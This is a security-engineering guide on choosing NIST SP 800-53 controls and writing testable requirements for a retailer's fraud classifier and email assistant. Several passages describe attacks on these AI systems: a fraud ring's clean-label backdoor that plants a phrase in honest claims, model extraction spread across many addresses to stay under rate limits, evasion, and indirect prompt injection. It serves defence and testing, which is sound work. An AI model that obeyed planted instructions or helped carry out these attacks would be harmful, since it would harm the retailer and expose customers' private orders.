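*Tailoring* adapts a baseline to one system. The team removes controls that don't apply, replaces those that are impractical, sets parameters and adds controls for risks the baseline doesn't address. DoD requires system owners to document deviations in the security plan and track any risk they leave open until it is resolved. The retailer should also record the reason for each deviation so that an auditor can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

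An *overlay* is a tailored set of controls that one group prepares for many organisations to use. The group chooses controls for one kind of system, explains how they apply and may set parameters or change the wording. NIST already lists overlays for supply chain risk and for protecting sensitive government information that isn't classified. The AI overlays will be optional, and NIST describes them as a starting point that organisations can use as much or as little as they like.

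### How NIST is building the AI overlays

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026) is an annotated outline prepared for a January 2026 workshop. It covers predictive AI, with two examples. The first is a model that predicts machine failures, like the factory's. The second is a model that screens résumés and learns from later hiring decisions. The retailer's fraud classifier is similar to the résumé model because both take inputs written by strangers and learn from employees' decisions.

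NIST's method has three steps:

1. Map the attacks in AI 100-2 to SP 800-53 controls.
2. Identify the controls that the organisation should already have because they belong to the moderate baseline.
3. Tailor the controls to the use case.

The outline contains 11 worked entries and names 48 more controls as candidates. Five of the 11 are already in the moderate baseline, but NIST kept them because an existing control may not cover the AI parts of a system. For example, a company can have a complete record of its approved server settings (CM-2, Baseline Configuration) that omits the machine-learning libraries, the data pipeline and the model's configuration. A team should therefore check that a control covers the model and its data before treating it as done.

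All 11 entries add discussion, but none changes a control's wording, and only the one for RA-5 fills in a parameter. There, NIST recommends scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". The first two conditions are useful because the retailer's classifier changes every month, but the third still leaves the retailer to set the interval.

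The method depends heavily on the assumption that the moderate baseline is in place. An overlay may include an enhancement without its base control, as the outline does with SC-7(10), because the organisation is assumed to have SC-7 already. A small retailer that has never used SP 800-53 could adopt every control in such an overlay and still have no firewall. It would first need to check that it has equivalents for the baseline controls the overlay leaves out. NIST asked workshop participants for alternatives to this assumption and intends to revisit it.

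### Three entries in detail

Each entry gives the control's lifecycle phases, an assumption, guidance and the NIST AI 100-2 identifiers of the relevant attacks. These identifiers have the form NISTAML.013, shortened here to .013.

| | AC-6, Least Privilege | SA-11(2), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes | No | No |
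| Phases | Continuous | Training; deployment | Deployment; maintenance |
| Assumption | The organisation may manage access to the AI system through its company-wide identity system | The methods are the same whether the organisation or a vendor develops the model | Exfiltration may do less harm during development and training, when ordinary IT measures may prevent it |
| Guidance, in brief | Give people, services, models and pipelines only the access they need | Keep the list of threats current, and track weaknesses in the model, data and tools | Stop users from drawing out information about the model or its training data, and test for this |
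| Attacks | .011 model poisoning; .013 data poisoning | .013 data poisoning; .022 evasion; .05 supply chain attacks; .051 model poisoning | .03 privacy compromises, and the four attacks under it, .031 to .034 |

For AC-6, NIST suggests giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents separate identities, and limiting each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. The account for the retailer's monthly retraining job could read refund verdicts and save a new classifier but couldn't open the mailbox or the order database, so someone who took over the job would gain little else.

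AC-6 helps against data poisoning when an intruder uses an overprivileged account to edit training data. It doesn't help against the fraud ring, which has no account, or against an employee with legitimate access who marks a friend's claims as honest. The trace should specify which route into the training data the control closes, because an entry that reads only "data poisoning: AC-6" would hide both gaps.

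Under **SA-11(2)**, the organisation requires the system's developer to model threats and analyse vulnerabilities. The control has blanks for the background information the developer must use, the tools and methods, the depth of the analysis and the criteria that the evidence must meet. NIST's guidance does not fill them in. The retailer could specify its threat register as the background information and the catalogues it used as the tools and methods. It could also require the developer to repeat the analysis whenever the classifier gets a new kind of input.

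Threat modelling doesn't block attacks by itself, so SA-11(2) can't be the only control the trace lists for a risk. A good threat model would also cover extraction, which isn't among the four attacks in the entry. The assumption is the most doubtful part, because a retailer that rents a language model can't tell whether its supplier's analysis is as thorough as its own unless the supplier shows it. The retailer can ask for that evidence in the contract. If the supplier refuses, the retailer should treat the model as unexamined.

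Companies ordinarily use **SC-7(10)** to stop intruders from sending files out of the network. The outline extends it to information that leaks through the model's answers. The attacks are model extraction (.031); *reconstruction* (.032), which recovers training data from the model; *membership inference* (.033), which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data; and *property inference* (.034), which reveals facts about the dataset as a whole.

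The control's aim makes sense, but the usual tools don't fit. A fraudster who copies the retailer's classifier needs only the automatic requests for proof of purchase that the retailer sends out, and a firewall wouldn't flag them. The retailer could instead limit how many claims one sender can make, or wait until an employee has looked at a claim before requesting proof. The control also calls for regular exfiltration tests, which work well here. Testers could build a copy of the classifier from its decisions, as a fraudster would, and measure how often the copy agrees with the original.

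The supporting quotation from NIST, that extraction works better when the attacker starts with more specific information, is less apt because it comes from the section of AI 100-2 on prompting generative models. An attacker might type the start of a document into such a model to make it complete the text, which the retailer's classifier can't do.

The retailer's training environment contains old customer emails, and copying them there does the same harm as extracting them later. DoD lists this kind of attack under the development phase and gives the example of a thief who uses stolen training data to build a substitute model. The retailer should therefore apply its ordinary protection against data theft during training, whatever phase the overlay gives for SC-7(10).

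### Checking the attack numbers

A team can check the rest of the mapping by looking up each number in Vassilev and colleagues' index and comparing the entry with the guidance. Several pairings match only loosely.

| Control | Attack in NIST's entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| SC-5(3), detecting denial of service | .031 model extraction | Indirect. Both attacks may involve a flood of queries |
| CM-4, analysing the impact of changes | .022 evasion | Weak. The guidance concerns configuration changes, but evasion leaves the model unchanged |
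| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | .024 targeted poisoning; .026 model poisoning | Partial. Scanners can find a flawed library but not a false refund verdict |
| SI-3(8), detecting unauthorised commands | .026 model poisoning | Partial. Much of the guidance concerns attackers learning about the model |
| SI-4(2), automated monitoring | .031 model extraction | Too narrow. The guidance also mentions poisoning and evasion |

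The clearest case is SC-5(3), which is paired with extraction even though the index has a closer match, *energy-latency* attacks (.014), whose inputs make a model use far more computing time or power than usual. NIST's guidance for SC-5(3) covers uncontrolled queries, poor performance and systems that overload themselves by retraining without limit, but not extraction. The pairing still has some logic, because a fraudster who quickly sent thousands of test claims would set off the same alarm as someone trying to stall the system. But a fraudster could spread the claims over six months and never set it off, so a team that relied on the pairing might wrongly believe it had dealt with extraction.

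Teams can also miss relevant controls because one attack may have several numbers, so it is safer to search by the attack's name. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a survey of known attacks, points out that AI 100-2 gives model poisoning three numbers (.011, .026 and .051), depending on the type of AI and the attacker's objective. The outline lists .011 under AC-6, .026 under CM-2, RA-5 and SI-3(8), and .051 under SA-11(2). Someone worried about a poisoned model from a supplier would naturally look up .051, the supply-chain number, and find threat modelling but no access controls.

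*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) matches model theft to AC-3, AC-4, SC-28 and IA-2, which cover access, data flows, stored data and user identity. None of these controls appears in NIST's worked entries for model extraction, which are SC-5(3), SC-7(10) and SI-4(2). Both lists can be right because a thief may copy the file of weights or imitate the model by querying it. Restricting access to the file stops the first kind of theft, and monitoring queries may catch the second. The threat name alone doesn't distinguish the two, so the register should describe how the attacker steals the model.

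The overlay outline uses the numbering from the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, which may change. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor, SP 2400-102, with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents, which have their own index.

### Attacks with no good control

Five of the index's 15 separately numbered attacks on predictive AI appear in none of the worked entries: clean-label poisoning (.012), energy-latency attacks (.014), clean-label backdoors (.021), backdoor poisoning (.023) and black-box evasion (.025). NIST may still have controls for them, because the outline is incomplete and gives no attack numbers for its 48 other candidate controls. One of those candidates is SC-5, the general control for denial of service, which would suit energy-latency attacks. Any control that works against evasion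 in general should also help against black-box evasion, where the attacker can't see inside the model.

Clean-label attacks are harder to defend against. The attacker can't change the labels, so every poisoned example is labeled correctly. The fraud ring's plan is a clean-label backdoor. Its refund claims are honest and employees correctly mark them as honest, but the classifier learns to associate the odd phrase with honesty, and the ring can later use that phrase in false claims. Under SR-4 (Provenance), the retailer would record that the emails came from customers, and the integrity checks in SI-7 would show that nobody had altered them. Reviewing a sample of verdicts wouldn't help, because the verdicts are right. The retailer would have to look for phrases that are suspiciously common among honest claims, or test each new classifier on false claims containing such phrases. SP 800-53 has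 general monitoring and testing controls that could cover this work, but they don't describe what to look for.

Evasion poses a similar problem. SI-10, Information Input Validation, rejects input that breaks the rules, such as letters in a field for numbers, but it would not reject a cleverly worded false claim sent in a valid email. SA-15(1), Quality Metrics, is probably the most useful entry in the outline for this purpose. NIST's guidance there covers resilience against known attacks, and NIST does not expect organisations to deploy models that miss the metrics they have set. The retailer can use this control to set a maximum failure rate and block monthly updates that exceed it, although the control won't make the classifier more resistant.

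For the assistant, the main gap is indirect prompt injection. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* pairs prompt injection with SI-10, AC-6 and AC-3. The two access controls are good choices because they limit what the model can reach if an injection succeeds. SI-10 is much weaker here because a malicious instruction can look like any other sentence in a customer's email. A filter may catch some wordings, but the retailer shouldn't rely on it to address the high-rated risk to its order records.

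When no control fits, the trace should record that, along with the nearest control and how much of the attack it would not stop. The remaining protection may come from outside the model. For instance, checking receipts against the order database would defeat many false claims that the classifier accepts, provided someone checks the accepted claims too. NIST also asked reviewers of the outline to suggest controls that SP 800-53 doesn't contain.

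### The Defense Department's broader lists

DoD's guide, whose second version dates from 14 July 2025, takes its threats mainly from MITRE ATLAS and groups them by lifecycle phase. For each phase, it gives a general mitigation and a list of controls. It marks each control for the infrastructure that hosts the model, for the model itself, or for both. The lists vary enormously in length. A count of the entries, with enhancements counted separately, gives:

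| Phase | Threats | Controls listed |
|---|---|---|
| Design and develop | 1 | 15 |
| Development | 4 | About 200 |
| Deploy and use | 23 | About 120 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 5 |

The design phase has one threat, an attacker who gets in through the supply chain by compromising hardware, data, software or the model. The 15 controls for this threat include supplier reviews, purchasing terms, risk assessment, provenance and protection against tampering. Nine apply to the infrastructure and 12 to the model, including six that apply to both. DoD assigns provenance only to the model, which is sensible. Its decision to apply the testing of suppliers' products only to the infrastructure is harder to justify, because a rented model is one of the products that most needs testing.

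Fifteen controls for one threat is reasonable, because a supply chain has many weak points. The retailer could use the list to write questions for its model supplier. The longer lists are harder to use because they don't pair threats with controls. A reader looking up evasion during deployment finds 22 other threats and about 120 controls, and can't tell which controls help against evasion. Some entries seem to be there for completeness. For example, DoD marks the notice users see before logging on and the emergency power switch as priorities for AI models.

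NIST's short list and DoD's long ones also differ. Six of NIST's 11 worked controls appear in DoD's lists, including AC-6 and SA-11(2). SC-7(10) doesn't, even though DoD lists model extraction and exfiltration among the threats to deployed systems. Neither document reliably identifies the controls a given system needs. DoD describes its tables as a reasonable starting point and leaves stakeholders to decide which controls are appropriate and feasible. The retailer's team can best use the tables as a final check, first choosing controls for its own risks and then skimming the relevant DoD list for anything it forgot.

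### Inheriting controls from the infrastructure

A system *inherits* a control when another system or organisation provides it. The retailer's classifier runs on company servers that are already in locked rooms, with account management and encrypted disks, so the team needn't build these controls again. DoD encourages models to inherit controls from their infrastructure, partly because this shows model developers which weaknesses in the infrastructure could affect their work.

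Inheritance often goes wrong because the existing control doesn't cover the new asset. The retailer's nightly backup may copy the order database but skip the folder of classifier weights. Its alarms may cover the servers but not the assistant's queries. In either case, an assessor could wrongly mark the control as inherited. The trace should name who provides each inherited control, the asset it covers and the evidence that it does. For the backup, the best evidence would be successfully restoring the classifier from it.

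Some controls are only partly inherited. For example, the company's identity system can provide the assistant's account, but only the people building the assistant know which orders it should be allowed to read. The team should split such a control into the part it inherits and the part it must implement itself. With a rented model, the supplier provides the physical security, and the retailer has to rely on a contract and an outside audit as evidence of that security.

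DoD requires teams to retest a model after administrators fix serious problems in the infrastructure, because an otherwise harmless update may change how the model behaves. At the retailer, that means rerunning the classifier's tests after a major software update on its server, even if nobody has changed the classifier.

About ten weeks after the second version of DoD's guide came out, the Department of War (2025), as the administration now calls DoD, announced a replacement for the risk process on which the guide is based. The new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Its ten principles include automation, continuous monitoring, inheritance and a focus on the controls that matter most. The department said the old process relied too much on static checklists and manual work.

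Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* quotes Georgianna Shea of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, who saw "a rearranging of current processes under a new name" and noted that the build phase had no measurable targets yet. The change matters little to teams outside the Department of Defense because the guide's control numbers still refer to the same safeguards. A defence contractor should check which process its customer now uses before copying the guide's authorisation steps.

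### When to use SP 800-218A

SP 800-53 is mainly about protecting systems and the organisations that run them. SP 800-218A, which NIST published in July 2024, is for people who build models. It adds practices for generative AI and other powerful general-purpose models to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SP 800-218). One practice is to confirm the integrity of training, testing and fine-tuning data before using it. SP 800-218A covers work up to a model's integration into other software, but not deployment or operation.

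The retailer should use SP 800-218A if it fine-tunes a language model. If it only rents one, it can still use the document to prepare questions for the supplier, such as how the supplier protects its weights and checks its training data. The fraud classifier is neither generative nor general-purpose, so SP 800-218 suits it better, with a few practices on data and weights added from SP 800-218A. In every case, the retailer still needs SP 800-53 or something like it for the running system, because even a carefully built model can be given access to every order.

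DoD likewise directs teams to SP 800-218 for model development and to SP 800-218A where appropriate. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a planned overlay that would connect SP 800-218A's practices to SP 800-53 controls. Until NIST publishes it, teams that use both documents have to connect the practices to the controls themselves.

### Which overlays exist

NIST has not finished any AI overlay. The newest document on the project's page, which NIST last updated on 20 October 2026, was still the January outline.

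| Planned volume | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Described in the January 2026 outline |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Annotated outline with 11 worked entries |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Planned |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Planned |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, alone or together | Planned |

NIST first aimed to publish a draft for public comment in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the date for the first two volumes to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026. It plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, but these delays make that date too uncertain to plan a launch around.

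The retailer can already borrow ideas from the outline for its classifier. For its assistant, it will need the volume on generative AI and probably the one on agents. NIST expects organisations to combine overlays in this way. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* also uses SP 800-53 as the starting point for its guidance on securing AI-enabled systems.

### Choosing controls without an overlay

The team can apply NIST's three steps itself, using the risks and outcomes it has already chosen. For each outcome in the target profile, it looks for a control that would produce the result, checks whether the moderate baseline includes it, and records what has to change for the AI system. The retailer's choices might look like this:

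| Wanted result | Control | In the moderate baseline? | What the retailer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads only the current customer's orders | AC-3, Access Enforcement, and AC-6 | Yes | A separate account, and a check in front of the database for every query |
| A change to an old refund verdict needs a second person | CM-5(4), Dual Authorization | No | The training data as one of the things the rule protects |
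| A person gets an alert about queries for several customers | SI-4(2), automated monitoring | Yes | A rule that links each query to the email behind it |
| The manager on duty can switch off the assistant | IR-4, Incident Handling | Yes | A switch, and permission to use it at night |
| The team keeps three earlier classifiers | CM-2(3), Retention of Previous Configurations | Yes | "Three" in the blank, and the weights in the backup |
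| The supplier gives notice of model changes | SR-8, Notification Agreements | Yes | "Changes to the model" in the blank for what to report |

All but one of these results depend on controls in the moderate baseline. The retailer could therefore have implemented the whole baseline, had a clean audit, and still let the assistant read every order. Most of the work is extending familiar controls to new kinds of assets.

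The team can then check each control by asking which risk would rise without it. If none would, the control may be a duplicate, or the trace may be missing the threat that justifies it. The retailer must still keep controls required by law or contract, whatever the rating. A second safeguard against a severe risk may also be worth keeping if it would still work after the first one failed. Other controls that reduce no risk take up time that the team could spend on the order database.

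## Writing requirements that can be tested

The retailer's chosen controls include AC-6, Least Privilege, with a separate account for the assistant and a check in front of the order database. AC-6 doesn't specify whether a customer may ask about a present that someone else ordered for her, or what happens when two accounts share one email address. The requirement has to specify both, or the developer building the check will have to guess.

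NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (SP 800-160 Volume 1, 2022) distinguishes mechanisms, policies and requirements, which people often confuse. A *mechanism* is a means of protection, such as an access check on a database. A *security policy* is the set of rules the mechanism enforces, such as which orders each customer may see. A *security requirement* specifies the capabilities the mechanism needs to enforce those rules. Two companies can install the same mechanism and configure it for different policies.

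Copying a control gives the retailer a mechanism but not a policy. The retailer should first write the policy in a sentence that customer service staff can correct: people who email about an order may learn about orders on their own account and no others. This answers the question about the gift. Somebody may object to the answer, and it is better to hear the objection before launch.

### The qualities of a good requirement

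The international standard on requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions, and lists nine qualities that each requirement should have. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, uses the same nine qualities and adds 42 rules for achieving them.

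| Quality | Meaning | How the retailer could get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | It meets a real need | A rule about images, when the assistant accepts only text |
| Appropriate | Its detail suits the thing it describes | A company-wide policy that fixes the number of test emails |
| Unambiguous | All its readers understand it the same way | "Suspicious emails" |
| Complete | It includes the conditions and limits | A pass mark without a number of attempts |
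| Singular | It states one thing | "Shall block injections and log them" |
| Feasible | Someone can meet it at acceptable cost and risk | "Shall never follow a planted instruction" |
| Verifiable | Someone can show whether the system meets it | "Shall be robust" |
| Correct | It represents the need behind it | A cap on emails per hour, when the need is to keep orders private |
| Conforming | It follows the agreed pattern | A paragraph from a supplier's brochure |

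The most common problems with AI requirements are that they are not feasible or cannot be verified. INCOSE advises writers to avoid absolutes such as "never" and "100%", vague words such as "adequate", and escape clauses such as "where possible". RTEMS, an open-source operating system project, bans the word "robust" in its *Requirements for Requirements*, though many machine learning specifications rely on it.

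INCOSE also advises against "not". This seems odd advice for security, where the whole point is usually to stop something.

### From a need to a constraint

The sensible way to follow that advice is to start with what the organisation wants to protect. NIST calls an informal statement of this a *protection need*, and people can make one without considering what might cause a loss. In NIST's example, a driver with a flat tyre loses control of the car whether a nail, a kerb or a knife caused the flat.

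The retailer needs to keep each customer's orders private from other customers, whether the exposure would come from a malicious email, a mistyped order number or a bug. A team that starts from the attack tends to write a requirement about malicious emails and test it only with malicious emails, which is the fault in the specimen requirement's test. NIST adds that business owners are typically unaware of assets such as the database key, so the engineers have to specify how those assets need to be protected.

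In *Security Requirements Engineering*, Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008) define a security requirement as a constraint on one of the system's functions so that it can be tested. Verifying that a bad thing never happens would require a tester to prove that there are no counterexamples. In their example, a system may give out personnel records only to human resources staff. The function is giving out records, and the constraint is who may receive them.

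The requirement still contains a negative, since "only" rules out an unlimited number of disclosures. But the tester now knows which function to test and can list the ways to reach it. For the retailer, the function is returning order records, and the constraint is that they belong to the sender's account.

#### Trust assumptions

Haley and colleagues also want an argument that the system can meet each requirement. They could not construct one for the personnel system until they added a login, because the computer had no way to identify who was making a request. The argument then depended on *trust assumptions*, statements about the world that the analyst accepts without proof. It was also open to *rebuttals*, conditions that would defeat it, such as a dishonest member of the department. They addressed that rebuttal by logging each use of a staff login and alerting the director to any use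 from outside the office.

The retailer's argument might run like this. The assistant can't show a stranger's order because a piece of ordinary code, which the team calls the order service, returns only the records of the email's sender. That is true if:

- the mail server verifies senders' addresses correctly;
- customers still control the mailboxes they registered;
- the order service learns the sender's address from the mail server and not from the language model, since a fooled model could supply somebody else's;
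- the order service is the assistant's only route to customers' data.

The last assumption may well be false. If the assistant can also search old emails for similar complaints, it can find a stranger's address there without querying the order service. Each assumption needs either someone to check it or a requirement of its own.

Haley and colleagues put part of their argument into formal logic and tried the method on an air traffic control project. A retailer can skip the formal logic but should still list the assumptions, which takes an afternoon and exposes the risk of forged email addresses.

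### Misuse cases, anti-goals and SQUARE

A *use case* describes how someone uses a system. Because ordinary use cases give less support for security, Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, extended the idea to *misuse cases*, which describe how someone abuses the system. Teaching slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology recommend building the use cases first, then adding the main misuse cases and looking for relationships between the two. For example, the use case "a customer asks where an order is" could be paired with the misuse case "a stranger plants an instruction in the question". *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases*, a thesis on one software team that tried the method, reports that it was easy to learn and use.

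The evidence comes from only one team, but the method takes little effort to try. If the threat register already describes each attack as a short story, misuse cases add only a diagram. The retailer can then skip them unless its customer service staff find diagrams easier to correct.

*Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (van Lamsweerde, 2004) proposes stating a security goal, negating it, and treating the result as an *anti-goal*, something an attacker wants. The analyst works out who would want the anti-goal and why, then builds an attack tree in which each branch ends in an action the attacker can take or a weakness in the software.

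In his banking example, this can find an attack that the usual defence misses. A thief wants an account number and its matching PIN. The familiar attack is to try many PINs on one account, which banks stop by blocking the account after a few wrong guesses. But the thief could also try one PIN on many account numbers. Each account gets at most one wrong guess, so the limit never applies. Researchers had reported a real attack of this kind.

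The retailer has the same gap. It had considered limiting the number of refund claims per sender to stop a fraudster from copying the classifier, but someone with 200 email addresses could stay under the limit at each one. The requirement has to limit claims per person, across all their addresses, or reduce what each reply reveals about the classifier.

Van Lamsweerde also lists responses to an anti-goal that help when prevention looks impossible. The team can weaken the goal, hand the task to a less vulnerable part of the system, hide the weakness from the attacker, restore normal service afterwards, or tolerate the attack and reduce its effects. He tried anti-goals on only four case studies and did not settle when the cycle of attack and countermeasure should end. The method is worth the effort for risks rated high and for any limit counted per user or per account, and most teams can use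 it without his temporal logic.

SQUARE, a process that Nancy Mead led at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has nine steps. The team agrees on definitions, identifies security goals, prepares supporting documents such as diagrams, assesses the risks, chooses a way of eliciting requirements, elicits them, sorts them, ranks them and inspects them. A team that has followed the derivation this far has already done most of this and can skip every step except the inspection. An easy way to inspect a requirement is to have two people who didn't write it each draft a test for it, because if the tests differ, the requirement is ambiguous.

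### A sentence pattern and four rewrites

INCOSE recommends choosing one sentence pattern and keeping to it, with the responsible system or party as the subject of an active verb. This one suits security:

> When [condition], [system or party] shall [response], [limit].

The order can vary a little. The pattern also works for people and companies: "At least 30 days before it changes the language model, the supplier shall give the retailer access to the new version." Nobody could test the four requirements below, so each comes with a replacement. The figures are invented.

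| Attack | Untestable version | Rewritten requirement | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | "Training data shall be protected from poisoning." | When the retraining job produces a classifier, the release script shall block it if adding any of the 50 phrases most typical of that month's honest claims makes it miss more than 5% of the false claims it had flagged. | Testers retrain on ten copies of the data, each with a different planted phrase, and confirm that the phrases work. The script passes if it blocks all ten classifiers and releases ten trained on clean copies. |
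| Evasion | "The classifier shall be robust to adversarial inputs." | When a sender who has seen the outcomes of 20 earlier claims rewords a false one, the classifier shall flag it at least 95% of the time. | Testers with the same knowledge reword 300 false claims, each based on a different past fraud. The classifier passes if it misses at most eight. |
| Prompt injection | "The assistant shall not obey malicious instructions." | When an outside email leads to a query, the order service shall return records only from the account that matches the sender's verified address. | Testers bypass the language model and send the service every type of query it accepts, with other customers' order numbers, blank fields and wildcards. It passes if it returns none of those customers' records. |
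| Model extraction | "The system shall prevent model theft." | When one person submits up to 1,000 claims from any number of addresses, the refund process shall reveal too little for a copy of the classifier to match more than 70% of its decisions. | Testers submit 1,000 claims, train a copy on the outcomes and try it on 500 new claims, half of which the classifier flags. The process passes if the copy agrees on at most 350. |

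Most of the effort went into writing the conditions, which specify how much the attacker knows and can do. "Robust to adversarial inputs" applies to both a fraudster with a stolen copy of the model's weights and one who has never written to the company, and no single test fits both.

The test criteria need as much scrutiny as the requirements. A release script that blocked every classifier would catch all ten poisoned ones, so the test also includes clean ones. In the extraction test, the mix of flagged and unflagged claims among the 500 matters. If these are ordinary claims and the classifier flags only a tenth of them, a copy that never flags anything will agree with it 90% of the time.

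None of the rewrites explains why it exists. INCOSE advises keeping reasons out of the sentence, and the trace is the place for them.

### Putting a limit on learned behaviour

The evasion requirement follows the same pattern as the prompt injection one, but it limits what a trained model does, which nobody can determine by reading the code. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the US Department of Defense and MITRE, notes that small changes to an input can change a model's output chaotically, and that testers can't cover every condition. Haley and colleagues wanted requirements that a system either meets or doesn't. For learned behaviour, that yes-or-no judgement has to apply to the result of a test with a known margin of error.

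Suppose that each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If 300 attempts all fail, the bound is about 1%. The shortcut overstates the bound for small tests. After ten failed attempts it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. Either figure is a poor result. In the poisoning test above, a release script that blocked all ten poisoned classifiers might still miss one in four.

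The bound means that a system with a success rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

A rule that allows no successes can fail good systems. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1% would fail the 300-attempt test about 26% of the time by chance. The team can allow one success in 473 attempts, or two in 628, and still support the same 1% limit. With one success allowed in 473 attempts, the same assistant would fail only about 8% of the time.

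#### What the calculation assumes

The bound assumes that the attempts are independent. If testers write 30 emails and reword each one ten times, the 300 attempts may provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, which would put the bound nearer 10%. Sending one email 300 times measures only how the system responds to that email.

*The test attacks resemble the real ones.* The bound applies only to the kinds of attack the testers sampled, and attackers who adapt to the defence will find other kinds.

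*The testers notice every success.* A script that searches replies for a customer's full address would miss a reply that gave only the street.

*The team fixed the number of attempts in advance and ran the test once.* An assistant with a 1% success rate passes the 300-attempt test about 5% of the time. If the team runs the test 14 times without changing anything, it has a roughly even chance of getting at least one pass, which it could then show the auditor.

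*The system stays the same.* A new model version, system prompt or retrieval store can change the rate.

Even when all of this holds, the result may be less reassuring than it looks. The specimen requirement calls for 400 emails. If all 400 fail and the team has no other evidence, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.75%. At that rate, an attacker who sends 300 emails has an 89% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that this chance is at most 5%, the team needs about 58 test emails, all of them unsuccessful, for every email the attacker can send, or some 17,500 in all. Software can send that many emails overnight, but writing 17,500 that really differ is much harder.

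The permitted miss rate should be based on the harm that misses cause. Suppose the retailer receives 2,000 false refund claims a year, averaging $80 each, and its management will tolerate losing $8,000 to claims the classifier misses. That is 100 claims, or 5%. The pass mark is therefore eight misses in 300, because a classifier that misses 5% or more of false claims would have at most about a 3% chance of passing. Allowing nine misses would raise that maximum chance above 5%.

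### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Such a calculation would not reassure a customer whose address had leaked. For that kind of harm, a *containment requirement* is safer, which limits what the system can do once the model has been manipulated. The prompt injection rewrite is an example. It does not depend on the language model's behavior, so the order service will refuse the query even if the assistant follows every planted instruction it reads.

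This reasoning predates language models. NIST distinguishes preventing a loss from limiting its extent, and recommends focusing on the effect to control rather than its cause, since nobody can know all the causes. It also prefers designs that make a loss impossible to ones that make it less likely. For example, if an assistant has no permission to issue refunds, developers don't need to test whether an email can make it issue one.

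Containment also changes the test. In the specimen requirement, testers send 400 emails and check what the database returns. A pass might mean that the order service works, or only that none of the emails fooled the model. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by sending queries straight to the service. The service's rules are ordinary code, so testers can try every type of query and a reviewer can read the code. An absolute limit, which INCOSE would usually discourage, is reasonable here because a developer can achieve it.

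A containment requirement protects only the routes it covers, and only if its trust assumptions hold. It suits harmful actions that ordinary code can recognise, such as reading another account, sending mail to a new address or spending above a set sum. A behavioural limit suits cases where the harm lies in the judgement itself. The retailer has a classifier because no access rule can distinguish a false refund claim from an honest one. If a single successful attack would be intolerable and no code can recognise it, the retailer shouldn't give the model that task.

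Some harms, such as promising a customer the wrong refund, call for both kinds of requirement. A behavioural requirement can limit how often the assistant makes this mistake, and a containment requirement can make the mail service hold every draft that mentions money until an employee has checked it against the order. But the employee is then part of the mechanism, as NIST would also count them, and employees sometimes miss errors. Testers could add wrong drafts to the queue and count how many get through, and they would need the same statistics as before.

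### When requirements conflict

A stricter requirement usually makes something else worse. Suppose the retailer can cut the share of false claims its classifier misses from 15% to 5% by flagging more claims. It would catch 200 more false claims a year, worth $16,000. But the share of honest claims it flags would rise from 2% to 8%. With 18,000 honest claims a year, 1,080 more honest customers would have to prove their claims, or about five for each extra false claim caught. The evasion requirement should therefore be paired with a limit on how many honest claims are flagged, because otherwise a developer could pass the test by flagging every claim.

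The order service has a similar drawback. A customer who writes from a work address instead of the registered one gets no help from the assistant. The retailer could relax the rule or have the assistant reply with a link to log in, which keeps the rule and takes the customer a minute.

Logging and privacy conflict more directly. To alert someone when one email leads to queries about several customers, the system has to record which email caused which query. The email's reference number and the account numbers are enough for this alert, so the system doesn't have to record the contents. An investigator would also want the text. The retailer might keep the text separately for 30 days under tighter access, and accept that it won't be able to reconstruct an attack it discovers in the third month.

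Many of the remaining cases depend on cost. A fraudster would learn less about the classifier if an employee read every claim before the system asked for proof. But reading 20,000 claims a year at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours, which is hard to justify for a risk the team rated low.

When prevention proves impossible or too expensive, Haley and colleagues let the team substitute a requirement to detect the breach and recover from it. The original requirement stays on record, which is useful because the reason for giving up on prevention may disappear when a better model or a cheaper safeguard arrives. The record of the decision should include the options the team considered, the one it chose and why, who bears the remaining harm, the manager who accepted it, and the change that would reopen the question. Who bears the harm deserves more thought than it usually gets, because customers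 bear most of the harm from a leak and nobody consults them.

### Evidence from practice

Recent research gives only indirect evidence of how teams specify security for machine learning. Jedrzejewski and colleagues developed their threat-modelling proposal with an industry partner. They report that current tools still require manual work and security skills, that companies use their own terminology and styles of diagram, and that nobody has validated, in industrial settings, methods for applications built on language models. Kapusta and colleagues describe how penetration testers may check for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks the machinery, so that a system passes both reviews without either group considering an input designed to mislead the model. They also list uncertainty about requirements among the reasons defence has been slow to adopt AI.

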